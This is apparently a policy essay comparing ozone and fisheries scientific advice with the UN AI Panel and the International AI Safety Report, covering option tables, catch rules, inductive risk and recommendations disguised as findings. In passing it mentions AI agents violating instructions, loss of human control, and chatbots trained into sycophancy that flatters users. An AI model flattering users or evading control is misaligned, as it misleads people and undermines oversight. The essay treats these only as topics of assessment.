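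A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and a few American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading AI models. With so few producers, an assessment can have a large effect by convincing one or two of them, as the Ozone Trends Panel did with DuPont. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while advanced AI is the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company could also stop adding to the ozone problem by ending CFC production, but an AI model whose weights are public can keep spreading after its developer withdraws it.

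The lack of substitutes is probably the biggest difference between AI and ozone. Customers wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold, but users of AI want the abilities themselves, and the same ability to find flaws in software can serve a defender or an attacker. Substitutes exist for some narrower problems. A company can replace a weak safeguard with a better one, or give an agent fewer permissions, and engineers could compare such choices much as the technology panel compares refrigerants.

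AI also lacks a treaty whose member governments set the questions for an assessment. The UN Panel's reports go to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI but have no controls to review. Governments receive an ozone assessment when they are due to decide whether to tighten a specific limit, so they have a reason to read it closely.

Fossil fuels are far harder to replace than CFCs, so comparing ozone with climate can't show that assessments work better without government approval. The Kigali amendment is a somewhat better test. HFCs matter mainly for the climate, and governments agreed to limit them on the basis of reports whose wording they had never approved. The amendment shows that governments can take a major climate decision without first approving the science line by line, which weakens the argument that they need to own the text. But HFCs have substitutes, so the ozone record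 gives little reason to expect similar success where a problem is harder to solve.

### What AI assessments could copy anyway

Governments could give the UN Panel a short list of questions for each report, with a deadline for answering them, and let its members add others. The General Assembly could adopt the list, or the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue could collect the questions from delegations. This would give developing countries much of the influence they want over the Panel's work without giving any government power over its findings. The list would need to be ready about a year before the report. The main risk is that governments fill it with topics that make their own policies look good, so members should be able to answer briefly that the evidence is too weak.

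The UN Panel and the Safety Report could also finish their summaries as the ozone scientists do, at a meeting where outside reviewers go through the text with the authors. The Panel's 40 members already meet in person, and adding 20 or 30 reviewers for a few days would cost far less than an intergovernmental session. It would also provide the outside review that the Panel's first report apparently lacked.

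Engineers from AI companies could advise on which safeguards are feasible through a separate technical committee, which would have to publish its members' interests and report minority views. The scientists judging how serious the risks are would then not have to negotiate with people whose employers would pay to reduce them. The AI assessments would need much more detailed rules on company ties before such a committee could be trusted.

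Option tables would be harder to copy, but they are possible for questions that researchers can answer by counting. Suppose governments were considering requiring developers to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. An assessment could list several thresholds and show how many of the past year's models and developers each would have covered, and how many of the models involved in serious incidents fell below it. Ministers could then see that a high threshold exempts small companies but misses certain incidents, and decide how much that matters to them. The table would not show how much risk the rule removes, and the assessment should say so beside the numbers, as the ozone scientists do when they leave out technical feasibility.

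## Fisheries advice: scientists calculate, ministers decide

Ozone scientists compare options without recommending one. Fisheries scientists also publish tables of options, but each year they must give a single figure for the largest catch they advise for the following year. They can do this without setting policy themselves because governments have already agreed, at least roughly, what they want from a fishery and how much risk to the fish they will accept. The scientists calculate the catch that follows from those choices.

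The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body in Copenhagen, does this for most of the North Atlantic. The European Union, Norway, Iceland, the United Kingdom and others request its advice. According to its *Advisory Plan* (2025), ICES covers more than 90% of the area's catches and draws on about 6,000 researchers. The plan has sections on credibility, relevance and legitimacy, so ICES judges its own work by much the same criteria that Cash and colleagues proposed.

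### From the fishing port to the advice

Scientists collect data in ports, on fishing boats and on research surveys. For mackerel in the northeast Atlantic, they sample the catch to find out how old the fish are, and every three years they estimate the number of eggs in the sea. They also trawl for mackerel each summer and tag live fish with radio chips to see how many turn up in later catches.

Nobody can count the fish directly, so a working group feeds these data into a model. The model estimates how many fish of each age are alive and how fast fishing is removing them. The group then projects what would happen to the stock under different catch levels.

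External reviewers mainly check the method, not each year's result. According to ICES (2019), a "benchmark" re-examines the data, the model and the danger levels for a stock every three to five years, and outside experts review the work throughout. Fishing companies and campaign groups can take part. A benchmark can change an assessment considerably. In 2025, the mackerel benchmark adopted a new estimate of how many fish die naturally, which raised both the estimated stock and the level that ICES considers safe.

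A drafting group writes the advice, and the Advisory Committee must approve it by consensus. ICES's *How we work* explains that each member country's government appoints scientists to this committee, and that officials from the bodies requesting advice may observe every step. The committee therefore falls somewhere between the government delegations that approve IPCC summaries and the independent scientists who write the ozone reports. With so many countries represented, a single ministry would find it hard to get a number that suits it past the other countries' scientists.

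Arguments continue after the committee reaches consensus. Its minutes from September 2022, published by ICES (2023), record that people in the drafting groups had challenged methods on which the committee had already agreed. According to the minutes, this was a sign of a healthy system, but some of the challenges were critical. Fishing groups also wanted the advice to acknowledge their "alternative perceptions" of the stocks, especially after ICES removed a section for information from stakeholders. The committee preferred to use more of the industry's data and was wary of allowing "alternative facts". It agreed to hold a two-hour workshop.

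### The catch rule

Unless governments ask for something else, ICES aims for maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that a stock can support over the long term. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) sets out the rule for turning that goal into a catch figure. The rule uses a target fishing rate and two stock sizes, measured by the weight of fish old enough to spawn. The fishing rate should fall when the stock is below the larger size, called the trigger level, and the stock may no longer produce enough young if it is below the smaller one, called the limit.

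When the stock is at or above the trigger level, scientists use the full target rate. When it is between the limit and the trigger level, they reduce the rate in proportion:

fishing rate = target rate × (stock ÷ trigger level)

Suppose the target rate is 0.30, the trigger level is 150,000 tonnes and the stock is 100,000 tonnes. The rate then falls to 0.30 × (100,000 ÷ 150,000), or 0.20.

If we ignore natural deaths, a rate of 0.30 means that boats catch about 26% of the fish in a year, not 30%, because the rate applies continuously to a stock that shrinks as the year goes on. The share caught is 1 − e^(−rate), so a rate of 0.20 gives about 18%. The catches in the table are calculated from these shares, assuming also that boats can catch every fish in the stock and that the fish don't grow.

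| Stock (tonnes) | Fishing rate | Share caught | Catch (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150,000 | 0.30 | 26% | 38,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 18% | 18,100 |
| 75,000 | 0.15 | 14% | 10,400 |

Under the rule, when the stock halves, the catch falls by almost three-quarters. Fishing crews would find such a cut very hard to accept if scientists had to argue for it each time. Because the rule is in place before a bad year, the scientists only have to defend their estimate of the stock.

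If the reduced rate would still leave the stock below the limit, ICES advises an even smaller catch that would bring the stock back to the limit by the end of the forecast. It advises zero catch if no fishing rate gives the stock a better than 50% chance of recovering to above the limit (ICES, 2024).

### Who chooses the goal and the risk

Governments can replace the default goal of maximum sustainable yield. If the governments that share a stock agree on a management plan, ICES bases its advice on that plan, provided its own tests show the plan is precautionary. A plan might limit how much the catch can change from year to year, so that crews have steadier incomes. If one government objects to the plan, ICES goes back to the default goal. This happened with the northern hake stock, for which one authority had adopted a plan. ICES (2025) notes the plan but bases its advice on maximum sustainable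 yield.

The scientists' calculations also involve choices. ICES treats fishing as precautionary if the stock has no more than a 5% chance of falling below the limit. It follows international guidelines, including a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks, but biology can't show that a 5% risk is acceptable and a 10% risk is not. ICES also acknowledges that maximum sustainable yield is a broad idea that doesn't specify what counts as yield, and it chose to use the weight of fish landed. A minister who cared more about profits or jobs might have chosen a different measure.

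The 5% risk figure can also mislead readers. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries* points out that ICES calculates this figure over the long term, and that the risk in the next year or two can be much higher even when governments follow the advice.

The 50% rule for depleted stocks is even harder to call pure calculation, because it accepts an even chance that the stock will still be below the limit after a year of restricted fishing. Members of the Advisory Committee thought in 2022 that the rule was working badly because it kept stocks low. They may be right, but how fast a stock should recover depends partly on how much income crews should give up now, and governments should decide that.

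Governments sometimes take back part of this choice. The EU asked ICES for a range of fishing rates around the target, and ICES calculated the rates that would reduce the long-term catch by no more than 5%. Ministers got more room to negotiate and knew how much of the long-term catch they might lose by using it.

### How the wording makes the advice conditional

ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) puts the largest advisable catch for 2026 at 174,357 tonnes "when the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) approach is applied". This is the most that boats should catch if governments want maximum sustainable yield. A government with a different goal can reject that limit and still accept the science behind it.

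People can easily leave out the condition when they repeat the advice. When Norway's Institute of Marine Research announced the following year's advice, it reported only that ICES advised catching no more than a certain amount. Most fishing crews probably hear the advice without the condition too. Under the *Advisory Plan*, ICES explains its advice but doesn't advocate that governments carry it out.

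The mackerel advice also shows the expected effects of other catch levels. ICES estimated the stock at 2.74 million tonnes in 2025, below both the trigger level of 4.12 million and the limit of 3.07 million. Reducing the target fishing rate of 0.191 proportionally gave 0.191 × (2.74 ÷ 4.12), or 0.127. At that rate, the stock would still have been more likely than not to be below the limit in 2027, so the stricter part of the rule applied and the rate fell to 0.072.

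| Choice for 2026 | Catch (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below the limit in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fishing | 0 | 39% |
| ICES's headline advice | 174,357 | 50% |
| Proportional reduction only | 299,010 | 57% |
| Full target rate | 435,390 | 65% |
| Same catch as in 2025 | 755,143 | 79% |

A minister can see from this table that catching an extra 125,000 tonnes would add seven percentage points to the risk. Whether the extra catch is worth the added risk is a political question that the scientists don't have to answer.

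The figures are much less certain than six digits suggest. More than 40% of the forecast stock for 2027 was fish aged two and three, whose numbers ICES had to assume because it had not yet measured them. ICES also gives very little weight to catches reported before 2000, because it suspects fleets underreported them considerably.

### How often EU ministers exceed the advice

EU fisheries ministers set legally binding catch limits, or quotas, in closed talks that last about three days each year. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared about 1,500 of these decisions with ICES's advice. Between 2001 and 2015, ministers set quotas on average 20% above the advice, an excess of about 470,000 tonnes a year. About seven in ten quotas exceeded the advice.

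Ministers set quotas above the scientific advice about as often in 2015 as in 2001, but the size of the excess fell from 33% to 7%. They may have come to take the advice more seriously, but some stocks were also recovering by then, and the advice is easier to follow when it allows a larger catch.

Ministers especially resisted cuts. Countries facing larger cuts under the advice generally received quotas further above it. Spain and Portugal, which faced the largest cuts, received quotas 37% above the advice.

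Carpenter and colleagues counted a quota below the advice as an excess of zero, so in their 20% figure a cautious quota for one stock does not offset an excessive one for another. They also had to guess how some of the advice matched the quota areas, because the European Commission did not provide its method when asked.

LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) reports that seven in ten quotas for 2016 were again above the advice, and that the total was 13% too high. It describes this as no progress since 2015, not as a setback, so the 13% may not be directly comparable with the earlier 7%.

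Recent decisions vary by stock. *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers raised the 2027 sprat quota by 44%, in line with the advice. They raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71% but kept it below the scientists' figure. Both stocks had room for a larger catch, however, which made the advice easier to follow.

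### The mackerel dispute

Northeast Atlantic mackerel is a harder case because several countries outside the EU also fish it. Catches have averaged 39% above the scientific advice since 2010. In 2018, fleets caught about 1.02 million tonnes, while the advised catch was 551,000 tonnes.

The governments mostly disagree about how to divide the fish. Mackerel spread north and west in the 2000s, into waters where few had lived before. Iceland caught less than 400 tonnes in 2005 and about 159,000 in 2011. Countries that had fished mackerel for decades didn't want to give up their shares, and the newcomers didn't want to leave the fish in their waters to others. With no agreement, each government declared its own quota, and together the quotas exceeded the catch ICES advised. A more credible assessment wouldn't have solved this, because ICES advises on the total catch, not on how to divide it.

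In December 2025, after ICES had advised a 70% cut, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom made their own deal. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. This is 71% above the catch ICES advised, but it exactly matches another row of ICES's table, which applies only the proportional reduction. The four governments could therefore use a figure that scientists had calculated while taking a greater risk than the scientists had advised. Option tables have this drawback even when, as here, they clearly separate the advice from the other scenarios.

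The four governments gave themselves about 79% of the total. Russia set its own quota of 67,548 tonnes, or almost 23% of the total, as The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports. Together these shares exceed 100%, even without counting catches by the EU and Greenland. In August 2026 the commission that regulates fishing in the area's international waters limited Russia's catch there to 1,495 tonnes.

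The result was still a large reduction. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's Havforskningsinstituttet, gives an expected catch of around 400,000 tonnes for 2026, more than twice the advice but about half the previous year's catch. ICES now estimates the stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit, and has doubled its advice to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11%* (2026) still reported the new figure as a cut, because fleets had caught far more than ICES had previously advised.

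The institute's mackerel specialist, Are Salthaug, credits both the smaller catch and a good number of two-year-old fish. The young fish, or a revised estimate, probably mattered more than the smaller catch. On ICES's 2025 figures, the stock would have been about 2.8 million tonnes in 2026 even if all fishing had stopped. The rule also raised the advised catch sharply once the estimate crossed the limit, although the stock was only slightly above it. If governments follow the advice for 2027, Salthaug sees a 33% risk that the stock will be below the limit again in 2028.

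The governments have continued to ask ICES for calculations. In their December deal, the four governments asked it to test long-term catch rules against goals they named: a high yield, a low risk of the stock falling below the limit, and stable catches. They also asked what would happen if catches were consistently 10%, 20% or 30% above the advice. ICES can answer this unusually honest question with conditional advice, without approving of the higher catches.

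In ICES's *Joint request HCRs Atlantic mackerel*, five governments asked for a quicker evaluation of rules that would permit limited fishing while the stock recovers. They requested it as a "technical service", which under guidelines from ICES (2016) can include extra catch options but carries no new recommendation from ICES. The label lets scientists answer a government's question without appearing to endorse the option.

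### The collapse of Canada's northern cod

The governments fishing for mackerel had sound advice but exceeded the recommended catch. In Canada, the scientific advice on northern cod was itself badly wrong for years. These cod lived off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where people had fished them for almost five centuries. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977. From then on, its Department of Fisheries and Oceans both managed the fishery and employed the scientists who assessed the cod.

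The department aimed to catch a little under a fifth of the fishable stock each year. But its scientists overestimated the stock during the 1980s, so quotas that looked cautious allowed boats to catch more than twice the intended share. The estimates were too high partly because the scientists relied heavily on how much cod offshore trawlers caught per hour. Trawler crews had good equipment for finding the remaining shoals, so their catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. Inshore fishermen, who had to wait for the cod to come to the coast, saw their catches fall. They told the department that its estimates were wrong, and in 1986 scientists working for the fishermen argued the same.

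In 1989 the department's scientists revised their estimate sharply downward. At the target fishing rate, the new figures implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes. The minister set a quota of 235,000, because a larger cut would have eliminated many jobs in Newfoundland. The government closed the fishery on 2 July 1992, when the spawning stock was roughly 1% of its level in the early 1960s. The closure put about 30,000 people out of work. It was meant to last two years, but Canada didn't reopen a commercial fishery until 2024, and then only a small one. By then its scientists had adopted a new assessment with a lower danger threshold.

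Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich (1997), in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, accused the department of suppressing its scientists' doubts. All three were university researchers, and Hutchings had worked at the department's laboratory in Newfoundland. They argued that officials had denounced independent work, interfered with scientific conclusions and disciplined scientists who discussed their published research in public. For example, official statements emphasized cold water as a cause of the collapse, although some of the department's own scientists had evidence that overfishing was to blame. Ministers and the public therefore heard one agreed account that hid how much the scientists disagreed. The three researchers wanted Canada to consider moving fisheries science into a politically independent organization.

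Doubleday, Atkinson and Baird (1997), who worked for the department, rejected the charge in a reply in the same journal. They defended the department's stock assessments as a peer-review process in which scientists could debate the evidence.

The department's defense is partly convincing. Its own scientists corrected the estimate in 1989, which would have been difficult if managers had suppressed every unwelcome result. The original error also came largely from misleading data, and scientists with complete freedom might have made it too. But even a thorough internal debate can end with the minister seeing only a single number. The critics are most convincing here, since officials who had known how uncertain the estimates were could have set lower quotas sooner. Their argument doesn't explain why the minister, who had a much better estimate in 1989, allowed almost twice the catch it implied.

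ICES has some protection against the problems the critics described. Its scientists work for many governments, and outside reviewers examine its methods. Neither guarantees a correct estimate, but a scientist who doubts an estimate could find colleagues in other countries whose careers don't depend on the same ministry.

### Catch rules for AI

Governments could use a similar rule for AI. Suppose they agreed that developers should add safeguards to any model that succeeds in more than 5% of its attempts to break into a standard test network. An assessment could then report which models exceed that limit and would therefore need safeguards if governments keep it. Scientists would run the tests and governments would remain responsible for the limit, so scientists would less often have to slip value judgements into the text.

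The rule would work only if people could measure the quantity reliably. Testers would have to agree on the network, the number of attempts and the computing power a model may use, since each affects the result. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a measured rate of 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. More attempts would narrow that range but would not show how often criminals will use the model or how much damage they will do. For loss of control, nobody has a measure that governments could put into a rule.

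AI thresholds would also go out of date sooner. ICES considers its target rates and trigger levels valid for up to five or ten years. The tasks AI agents can handle double in size within months, so a benchmark review every three to five years would be far too slow. Companies would object, with some reason, if the limit moved every few months. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on how testers should update the threshold.

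Governments that manage fisheries share a basic goal, since none of them benefits if the fish disappear. The governments that receive the UN Panel's reports have not agreed on a comparable goal for AI, so the Panel's members would have to choose one themselves. They could instead calculate results for several goals, as ICES does when governments ask it to test a range of trigger levels. A table of those results would be useful to governments that disagree, but they would still need to help choose which goals to include.

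Even a clear goal and a good measurement wouldn't make governments follow the advice. Each country that fishes mackerel gains from its own extra catch and shares the damage with the others. Countries and companies competing over AI are in a similar position if each gains from releasing a powerful model early and everyone bears the risk. The UN Panel could estimate what happens if only some developers keep to a limit, adapting the most useful question the mackerel governments asked.

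The UN Panel could also print its past advice beside what governments did, as ICES does. The 2025 mackerel advice lists the advised catch, the quota and the actual catch for every year from 1998 to 2024, so readers can see how far quotas and catches have departed from the advice. A similar table in the Panel's annual report could list its main findings from earlier years, what governments and companies did afterward, and whether the findings proved correct, though this would embarrass some governments and sometimes the Panel.

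Canada's experience is a warning that employers can discourage scientists from speaking openly. British government staff make up most of the Safety Report's secretariat, and the next edition's rules could state that they and the report's writers may publish their disagreements without their employers' permission. The rules should also cover interviews with journalists, because the Canadian critics complained, among other things, that scientists got into trouble for talking about research they had already published.

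## Where describing AI risk becomes prescribing policy

In fisheries, governments choose the goal and the acceptable risk before scientists calculate a catch, whereas AI scientists often make such choices themselves, sometimes without noticing. Both AI assessments have a rule against recommendations. The Safety Report follows it fairly well, but the UN Panel's first report contains several recommendations, most of them worded as findings.

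### Choosing topics and words

An assessment can't cover everything, so someone has to decide which risks matter most, and that is a value judgement made before any evidence is considered. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its July 2026 report covers "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but doesn't explain what makes one more pressing than another. The list would change depending on whether the standard was harm to many people now, possible harm to far more people later, or whether governments are about to legislate on the risk.

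Bengio and colleagues say the 2026 Safety Report focuses on emerging risks because uncertainty is greatest there. That is sensible, but someone who ranked risks by how many people they harm today would choose other topics, and no experiment could prove that choice wrong.

Values also affect the choice of words. The UN Panel warns that AI capabilities are outrunning risk management, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It doesn't define "catastrophic", and its examples of malicious use range from biotechnology to fraud. A wave of fraud and an engineered pandemic call for very different precautions. California's 2025 law on advanced AI does set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An assessment could use a published threshold like this and name its source.

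Two true sentences can also put the burden of proof on different people. The UN Panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. A reader of the first sentence might expect developers to prove their systems safe, while a reader of the second might expect critics to prove those systems dangerous.

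### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can avoid value judgements when they report findings. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis and a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

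Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A simple calculation shows why it involves values. Suppose a company has to decide whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cost $990 million. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worth adding when

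*p* × 990 > (1 − *p*) × 10

which is true when *p* is above 1%. Someone who put the harm at $90 million would add them only above 10%. If both people thought the probability was 5%, they would agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to treat the model as dangerous.

AI companies already make this kind of decision. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. "Could not rule out" is a low standard of proof, and the companies presumably chose it because they thought missing a real danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm.

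Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that the same problem arises long before scientists draw a conclusion. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant. When other pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver, they counted different numbers of tumors. A pathologist judging a borderline slide risks either causing needless regulation by counting it as a tumor or missing a poison by counting it as healthy.

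People who test AI models also face borderline cases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about making a pathogen, and experts judge four answers clearly useful and six partly useful. The rate of dangerous help is 4% or 10%, depending on whether the testers count the partly useful answers.

### Reporting probabilities instead

The main objection is that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought they should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that different uses of the same finding can require different standards of proof. We might be sure enough that a vaccine contains no live polio virus to give it to pet monkeys, but not to children. A scientist who doesn't know how people will use the vaccine can't choose a standard. On this view, an AI assessment should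 report the 5% and let each government apply its own threshold.

Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, and needs a standard of proof for that too. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. He is probably right about what a scientist privately believes, but assessment writers publish figures and have to decide when one is good enough to print. Douglas's argument is even harder to avoid, because the figure depends on earlier decisions about borderline cases.

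*In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Betz, 2013) offered a more practical answer. Scientists can hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, by giving a range, stating only that something is possible, or spelling out their assumptions. In the invented test, they could report that 4% to 10% of the answers were useful, depending on how they count partial help. Betz used the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty to show that large assessments can work this way.

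Hedging can make a claim safe but useless, since almost anything is "possible". In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Steele (2012) argues that advisers often have to fit their beliefs into standard categories such as "likely". If a belief fits none of them exactly, the adviser must consider whether overstating or understating the danger would be worse.

Betz's advice works well for test results and other quantities, and AI assessments should follow it more often. It doesn't settle which topics to cover, nor did Betz claim that it did. Where some judgement remains, Douglas (2009) suggested a useful limit in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, which is that values may affect how much evidence a scientist requires but may not count as evidence. An author who fears AI may report a danger on weaker evidence than a colleague would, but may not treat the fear as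 a reason to think the danger is real. Readers can allow for this only if authors state their standard of proof.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments also face inductive risk, in the form of the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues warn that rules adopted too early may be ineffective or harmful, and that waiting may leave society unprotected.

Their chapters on risk management contain an example of each mistake. Some governments used the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need extra precautions. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, so these rules may miss some capable models. But waiting can be risky with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a developer releases one and someone later discovers that it is dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

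The Safety Report's version counts as a finding because it describes both mistakes and leaves governments free to decide which would be worse. The version from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives readers more reason to act than to wait. It warns that by the time evidence arrives, it "might be too late" to act, but it describes early decisions only as lacking scientific grounding and doesn't mention that a premature rule could do harm.

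Governments have more than the two choices that the word "dilemma" can suggest. They can also pay to get evidence sooner, or adopt a rule that expires unless they renew it. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures have costs too, but a government can support them without deciding how dangerous AI is.

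### Recommendations in the UN Panel's report

The Panel discusses at length why many countries can't develop advanced AI alone. It concludes that they may have to pool data, money, computing power and talent, and that financing from several sources, "including the Global Fund on AI proposed by the UN Secretary-General, may help".

Taken literally, this sentence is a finding so cautious that it could hardly be false, since almost any fund may help someone. In context it is a mild recommendation, because the Panel names one proposal that governments have not yet settled, cites no evidence for it and compares it with no other source of money. The proposal also came from the official who had recommended all 40 of the Panel's members for appointment. That was a good reason to leave the sentence out, even though it doesn't show that he influenced it.

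At least one reader took the Panel's discussion of the fund as advice. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) calls the fund the Panel's "proposed response" to countries' dependence on foreign technology. He objects that countries could become more dependent on large technology companies if those companies contributed computing power and models to the fund. This is a serious objection, and the Panel could have reported it beside the fund's possible benefits.

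The Panel's sentence about a UN platform is a clearer recommendation. The Panel lists places where developers, governments and scientists already meet, such as AI summits and standards bodies, but calls them "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and writes that "more sustained processes are needed". It then describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks that include every country.

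The word "promising" expresses approval, and the UN is the only possible new host the Panel considers. The standard also favors the UN, because no other organization includes nearly every country. A government that cared more about quick agreement between the few countries with leading developers might prefer a smaller forum. The United States had already objected in February that the UN was overreaching on AI, so the choice of host was politically contested.

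The Panel recommends a policy when it writes that "a balanced approach to AI governance would draw on a wide instrument spectrum", combining binding laws with voluntary measures such as codes of ethics and technical standards. The word "would" makes this read like a conditional statement, but "balanced" isn't a goal that a government could accept or reject, since nobody asks for an unbalanced approach. Yet the Panel states elsewhere that there is only thin evidence on how well any of these instruments work.

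### The Safety Report's chapters on risk management

Bengio and colleagues are more careful. They introduce the section on risk management practices as descriptive and say policy recommendations are outside its scope. They also recognize that the acceptable level of risk may differ between regions. Most sections end with "challenges for policymakers", which are usually questions governments have to answer, such as whether to support research on safeguards.

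They also attribute value judgements to the people who hold them. For example, they write that some experts consider loss of control likely enough to "merit attention" because it could be so severe. A reader can accept this as a finding about what experts think without agreeing with them.

Even so, a neutral description can sound like approval. The section has a long table of the safety frameworks in which AI companies explain how they will manage serious risks. Many contain "if-then commitments", which state what a company will do if a model reaches a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain. But in a foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls if-then commitments one of the "practical approaches" that the report highlights. The space a policy gets can therefore affect readers as much as the wording does.

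The table below sorts other passages from the two reports.

| Report | Passage | Type | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Panel | Students who relied on an unrestricted chatbot did well in practice but worse in a later test | Finding | It describes the result of a field experiment |
| UN Panel | Better access to computing power "would reduce dependency" for countries that lag behind | Conditional statement | Governments can decide how much they value independence |
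| UN Panel | Banning minors from generative AI "would conflict with" useful education and health applications | Recommendation | It gives a cost of the ban but none of the possible benefits for children |
| UN Panel | AI agents are a change that "demands action" | Recommendation | Weak oversight is a finding, but whether it requires action depends on values |
| UN Panel | The "most urgent governance shift" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it | Recommendation | It ranks policies without comparing their effects |
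| Safety Report | Nobody has an established way to check developers' decisions about acceptable risk before a release | Finding | It doesn't say who should do the checking |
| Safety Report | Several layers of safeguards "may be needed to prevent certain harmful outcomes" | Conditional statement | It gives the purpose of the safeguards |
| Safety Report | Developers "should not release" open-weight models without evaluating the risks | Recommendation | It applies to every such model and leaves out the cost of testing |

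Some of these are close calls. The sentence about open-weight models is arguably conditional because it begins with a goal, "to avoid catastrophic harm", but almost everyone shares that goal. The dispute is over which models are dangerous enough to need testing. Bengio and colleagues handle this better earlier in the same section, where they write that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open release may outweigh the risks, depending on the "risk tolerance" of whoever decides.

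### Do frontier risks crowd out present harms?

Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN Panel's report gives so much prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and so much less to the inequalities and widespread harms that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want to know how the Panel chose and ranked its topics.

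How the report divides its space only partly supports this criticism. The Panel's findings on human rights, democracy, culture and children take up about five pages, while security and the environment share about three. The report covers sexualized deepfakes of children, discrimination, and translation errors that could kill patients. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, one system translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". But environmental damage gets a single bullet point in the section it shares with security, while a box on AI's hacking abilities runs to more than a page.

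The criticism grew stronger in September, when the Panel chose loss of control as the topic of its first thematic brief. An urgent incident may justify that choice, but the Panel would need to explain its reasons. Governments could resolve much of this criticism by sending the Panel a list of questions to answer, as they do for the ozone assessments.

### Are existing laws undervalued?

Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel dwells on the weaknesses of AI governance instead of building on laws and agreements already in force, such as the EU's AI Act, China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. In their view, describing existing rules as unfit for advanced models could encourage governments to intervene at their own discretion. Their example is an American export-control order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two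 models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the Panel's report, so the report can't have caused it, but it illustrates their concern.

The Panel writes that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. It cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which found that human rights considerations had effectively guided those decisions. In health care, the Panel finds that AI built for a specific task such as diagnosis fits within existing regulation.

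But elsewhere the Panel calls current governance instruments "insufficient" and writes that institutions built for older software don't fit AI agents. These statements can be true together, since a good law can fail if nobody adapts or enforces it. Still, a minister reading quickly could find support in the report both for new laws and for keeping the old ones. The Safety Report's account is easier to defend. Bengio and colleagues describe new requirements in the EU, South Korea and California, and conclude that it is too early to assess their effects in detail.

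### Does the definition of AI hide human responsibility?

A definition can affect policy too, because governments copy definitions into laws. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the Panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's 2024 law still describes AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither a designer nor an objective.

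Salvaggio finds the same habit in the rest of the report. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. He replies that companies trained the chatbots in ways that strengthened this tendency and then released them. This difference matters for policy because the obvious response to a problem caused by chatbots is to monitor them, while a government might consider making a company liable for harm it caused.

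Salvaggio goes too far when he writes that the people responsible are "effectively absent", because the report names them in several places. He himself quotes its statement that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm. The Panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make many decisions about safeguards and releases internally. It cites evidence that training after a model's initial development can make the model up to 51% more persuasive.

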